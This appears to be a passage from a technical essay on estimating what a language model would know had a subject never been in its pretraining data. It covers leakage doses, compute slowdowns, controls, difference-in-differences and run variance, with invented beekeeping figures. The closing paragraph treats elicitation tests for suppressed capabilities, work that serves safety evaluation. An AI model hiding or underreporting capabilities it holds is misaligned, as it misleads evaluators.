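For the 64-million-parameter model, the ratio stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. Smaller models, down to 8 million parameters, had higher ratios. These figures apply only to gradient masking. A filtered model's ratio is 100% by definition, because the model trains normally on whatever the filter missed. The improvement with size therefore does not show that larger filtered models make cleaner baselines.

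With a real subject, the curve doesn't start at zero, since the filtered data already contain an unknown amount of leaked text. Suppose that scores follow

score = s₀ + b × log₂(1 + (L + d) / c)

where L is the leaked text, d is the added dose, s₀ is the score with no exposure at all, and b and c are constants. Rearranging gives

score = (score with no added dose) + b × log₂(1 + d / (c + L))

An experimenter can estimate b and the sum c + L from a series of doses, but not L alone. Suppose each doubling of a large dose adds 3 points, so b is 3, and the first 20 million tokens also add 3 points. Then c + L is 20 million, so there are at most 20 million tokens of leaked text. To separate L from c, the experimenter needs a subject with no leakage, such as an invented one. If its curve gives c = 10 million, then L is also 10 million, and the leaked text has raised the baseline by 3 × log₂(1 +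 10/10) = 3 points.

Nobody seems to have combined the two methods this way. The calculation assumes that models learn the real and invented subjects equally fast, and that they learn as much per token from leaked text as from the added text. It also takes a lot of compute, since every dose of a whole subject needs its own pretraining run.

### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

Like Shilov and colleagues, Rathi and Radford convert a filtered model's error into the computation an unfiltered model would need, which they read off a line through the results of unfiltered models of several sizes. The slowdown is

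slowdown = computation used by the filtered model / computation an unfiltered model needs for the same error

For their largest models it was over 7,000 when they replaced medical tokens with a placeholder, and about 30 when they removed whole documents. Here too, computation grows roughly with the square of the parameter count, so the two filtered models, with 1,816 million parameters each, predicted medical text about as well as unfiltered models with

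1,816 / √7,000 ≈ 22 million parameters

1,816 / √30 ≈ 332 million parameters

Rathi and Radford describe a series of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, covering about a 900-fold range of computation. The 7,000-fold figure probably comes from extending the line below the smallest of these models, so it is less certain than the 30-fold figure.

Error falls very slowly as computation grows, so a small difference in error corresponds to a huge ratio of computation. A 7,000-fold slowdown therefore doesn't mean the model has a seven-thousandth of the medical knowledge. If error were proportional to computation raised to the power −0.05 (an invented but plausible exponent), a 7,000-fold slowdown would mean 1.56 times the error, and a 30-fold slowdown would mean 1.19 times the error.

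Relearning budgets measure how hard it would be to teach the model medicine afterwards, which the figure also doesn't show. The placeholder model needed only 13 times as much text as a suppressed one.

Equivalent exposure is a better unit for a baseline than equivalent model size, because a dose series keeps the model's size and the rest of its training data fixed. A filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters may predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one with 22 million, but the small model is worse at everything else. Both measures still reduce the subject to one number, so a model that knows a little about every disease could get the same figure as one that knows a few diseases well.

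### Removing something else instead

Removing any large body of text may affect a model's general ability. To measure this effect, an experimenter can pretrain a third model on data with an equal amount of unrelated text removed instead.

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a control of this kind in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* to study how models learn grammar. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they estimated how strongly each training sentence pushed a model towards preferring grammatical sentences. They set aside the sentences that contained the phenomenon, then removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the text. For the control, they removed 60,000 random sentences with the same lengths and similar word frequencies. They retrained each model with the original's starting weights and data order, and repeated the experiment with five sets of starting weights.

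Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the random ones in all 75 comparisons, by a median of about 12 points. Compared with training on all the text, removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy by a median of 11.4 points, so removing the random ones evidently lowered accuracy very little.

Removing text could harm general ability more in other experiments. These models had only 67 million parameters, were trained on the same text 40 times, and were tested on grammar instead of facts. A subject filter also tends to remove research papers and encyclopedia articles, which may teach a model more than random sentences do. A fair control for a biology filter would remove similar documents on a distant subject, such as astronomy papers. This control has so far only been proposed for the removal of a whole subject.

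With or without the third model, a method from econometrics called difference-in-differences can correct for a general loss:

specific loss = (unfiltered − filtered, on the target) − (unfiltered − filtered, on general tests)

Suppose that researchers filter out beekeeping and get these invented scores on four-option tests.

| Model | Beekeeping | General |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 62% | 58% |
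| Filtered | 37% | 56% |
| Unrelated text removed | 61% | 57% |

The specific loss is

(62 − 37) − (58 − 56) = 23 points

The calculation assumes that the effects add, so a general weakness that lowers the general test score by 2 points must also lower the beekeeping score by 2 points, whatever the model knows about bees. The third model provides a check because it lost no beekeeping text. Its specific loss should be zero, and it is: (62 − 61) − (58 − 57) = 0. A result of 3 would mean that general damage lowers beekeeping scores more than general test scores.

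The check could still miss a problem near chance level, where a model has fewer points to lose. The filtered model kept 31 of the unfiltered model's 33 above-chance points on the general test. If general weakness reduced its beekeeping score in the same proportion, a filtered model without that weakness would score

25 + 12 × 33/31 ≈ 37.8%

and the specific loss would be 24.2 points instead of 23. That difference is small next to the sampling error, which is more than 4 points either way with 1,000 beekeeping questions if the errors are independent.

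Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, applied the same method within a single training run, so they needed no second model. They measured how much better a model predicted a batch of text after training on it, then subtracted the improvement over the same period on text it never trained on. They assumed that the model's predictions would have improved equally on both texts if it hadn't trained on the batch.

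This method takes much less compute than retraining, but it measures memory for particular texts rather than knowledge of a subject. A model that trains on half of all articles about bees will also get better at predicting the other half. The method would subtract that shared improvement, which is what an experimenter studying beekeeping knowledge wants to measure.

### Two filters and several runs

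A weak filter leaves more target text in the data, while a strong one removes more of the neighbouring subjects and more general text. If nothing else differed, the ideal baseline's score would lie between the scores of the two filtered models. But those scores aren't guaranteed bounds. O'Brien and colleagues' strongly filtered model scored slightly higher than their weakly filtered one on the robust questions, and both filters missed whatever their shared word list missed. Using two filters that find target text by different methods would give safer bounds.

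Using several test formats keeps readers from mistaking one format's floor for the model's level of knowledge. Rathi and Radford measured prediction error and used multiple-choice, cloze and free-response tests. They had the free responses graded for relevance, coherence and correctness, and added everyday requests as a control. Models trained with token filtering were far less coherent on health questions but performed about normally on the everyday requests, so their trouble with health questions didn't come from a general inability to write.

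Repeating the training runs shows how much of a difference is due to chance. Shilov and colleagues averaged three runs in their Wikipedia experiment, but three is not many. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the 95% margin on the average is

4.30 × 1.5 / √3 ≈ 3.7 points for three runs

2.78 × 1.5 / √5 ≈ 1.9 points for five runs

The multipliers, from Student's t-distribution, are large because so few runs give a poor estimate of the variation itself.

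Experimenters may also be able to reduce the variation. Bordt and Pawelczyk kept the unchanged text in its original position, and the two models' training errors rose and fell together from batch to batch even after 70% of training. A filter could do the same by replacing each removed document with a harmless one of equal length, instead of deleting it and shifting everything after it. The two runs would probably diverge more with 8% of the text replaced than with 2%.

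Matching models on general scores removes a remaining gap in overall ability, but it can widen the gap in neighbouring subjects. This matching takes almost no extra work when earlier versions of a model are available, as in the relearning test by Shilov and colleagues.

### Reporting a range

Researchers have tried most of these methods separately, but combining them in one report is a proposal. Suppose the beekeeping researchers treat their first filter as the strong one and train another model on weakly filtered data. The weakly filtered model scores 40% on beekeeping and 57% on the general test. They train each model five times and report averages. They also run a dose series, which shows, as worked out earlier, that leakage may have added up to 3 points.

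| Step | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Measured score | 37% (strong filter) | 40% (weak filter) |
| Correct for lost general ability | 39% | 41% |
| Subtract possible leakage | 36% | 41% |
| Allow for variation between runs and questions | 32% | 45% |

The second row adds back each model's deficit on the general test, which is 2 points for the strong filter and 1 for the weak. The low end then allows for 3 points of leakage and the high end for none. The last row adds a margin of 4 points either way, enough to cover the variation between the five runs and the sampling error on 1,000 questions. The range is cautious because each end pushes every uncertainty in the same direction, so the true value is probably nearer the middle.

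The researchers would then report that a model that never learned beekeeping should score between 32% and 45% on this exam. The usual correction for guessing, with the unfiltered model's score of 62%, gives

(0.62 − 0.45) / (1 − 0.45) ≈ 31%

(0.62 − 0.32) / (1 − 0.32) ≈ 44%

The unfiltered model learned between 31% and 44% of the answers from beekeeping text. A chance-level baseline would have given 49%, which is above that range. The researchers would need a separate range for cloze questions, and another for a model of a different size.

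All this takes a lot of compute. Training the unfiltered model, the two filtered models and the control with unrelated text removed five times each makes 20 runs. Each *Deep Ignorance* model took about 15,600 processor-hours to train, so 20 runs of that size would take about 312,000, not counting the dose series. A team could run the controls on small models and train only a few large ones, but it would have to assume that the corrections also apply to the large models.

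An elicitation test also needs a range for how much the baseline improves when the experimenter fine-tunes it or adds worked examples to the prompt. Suppose a model that never learned beekeeping would gain between 4 and 9 points, and a suppressed model gains 35. A cutoff halfway between the two then falls between 19.5 and 22 points. If a model of unknown history gains 30 points, that counts as elicitation at either end of that range. If it gains 21, the answer depends on the exact cutoff, and the researchers should report the result as undecided.
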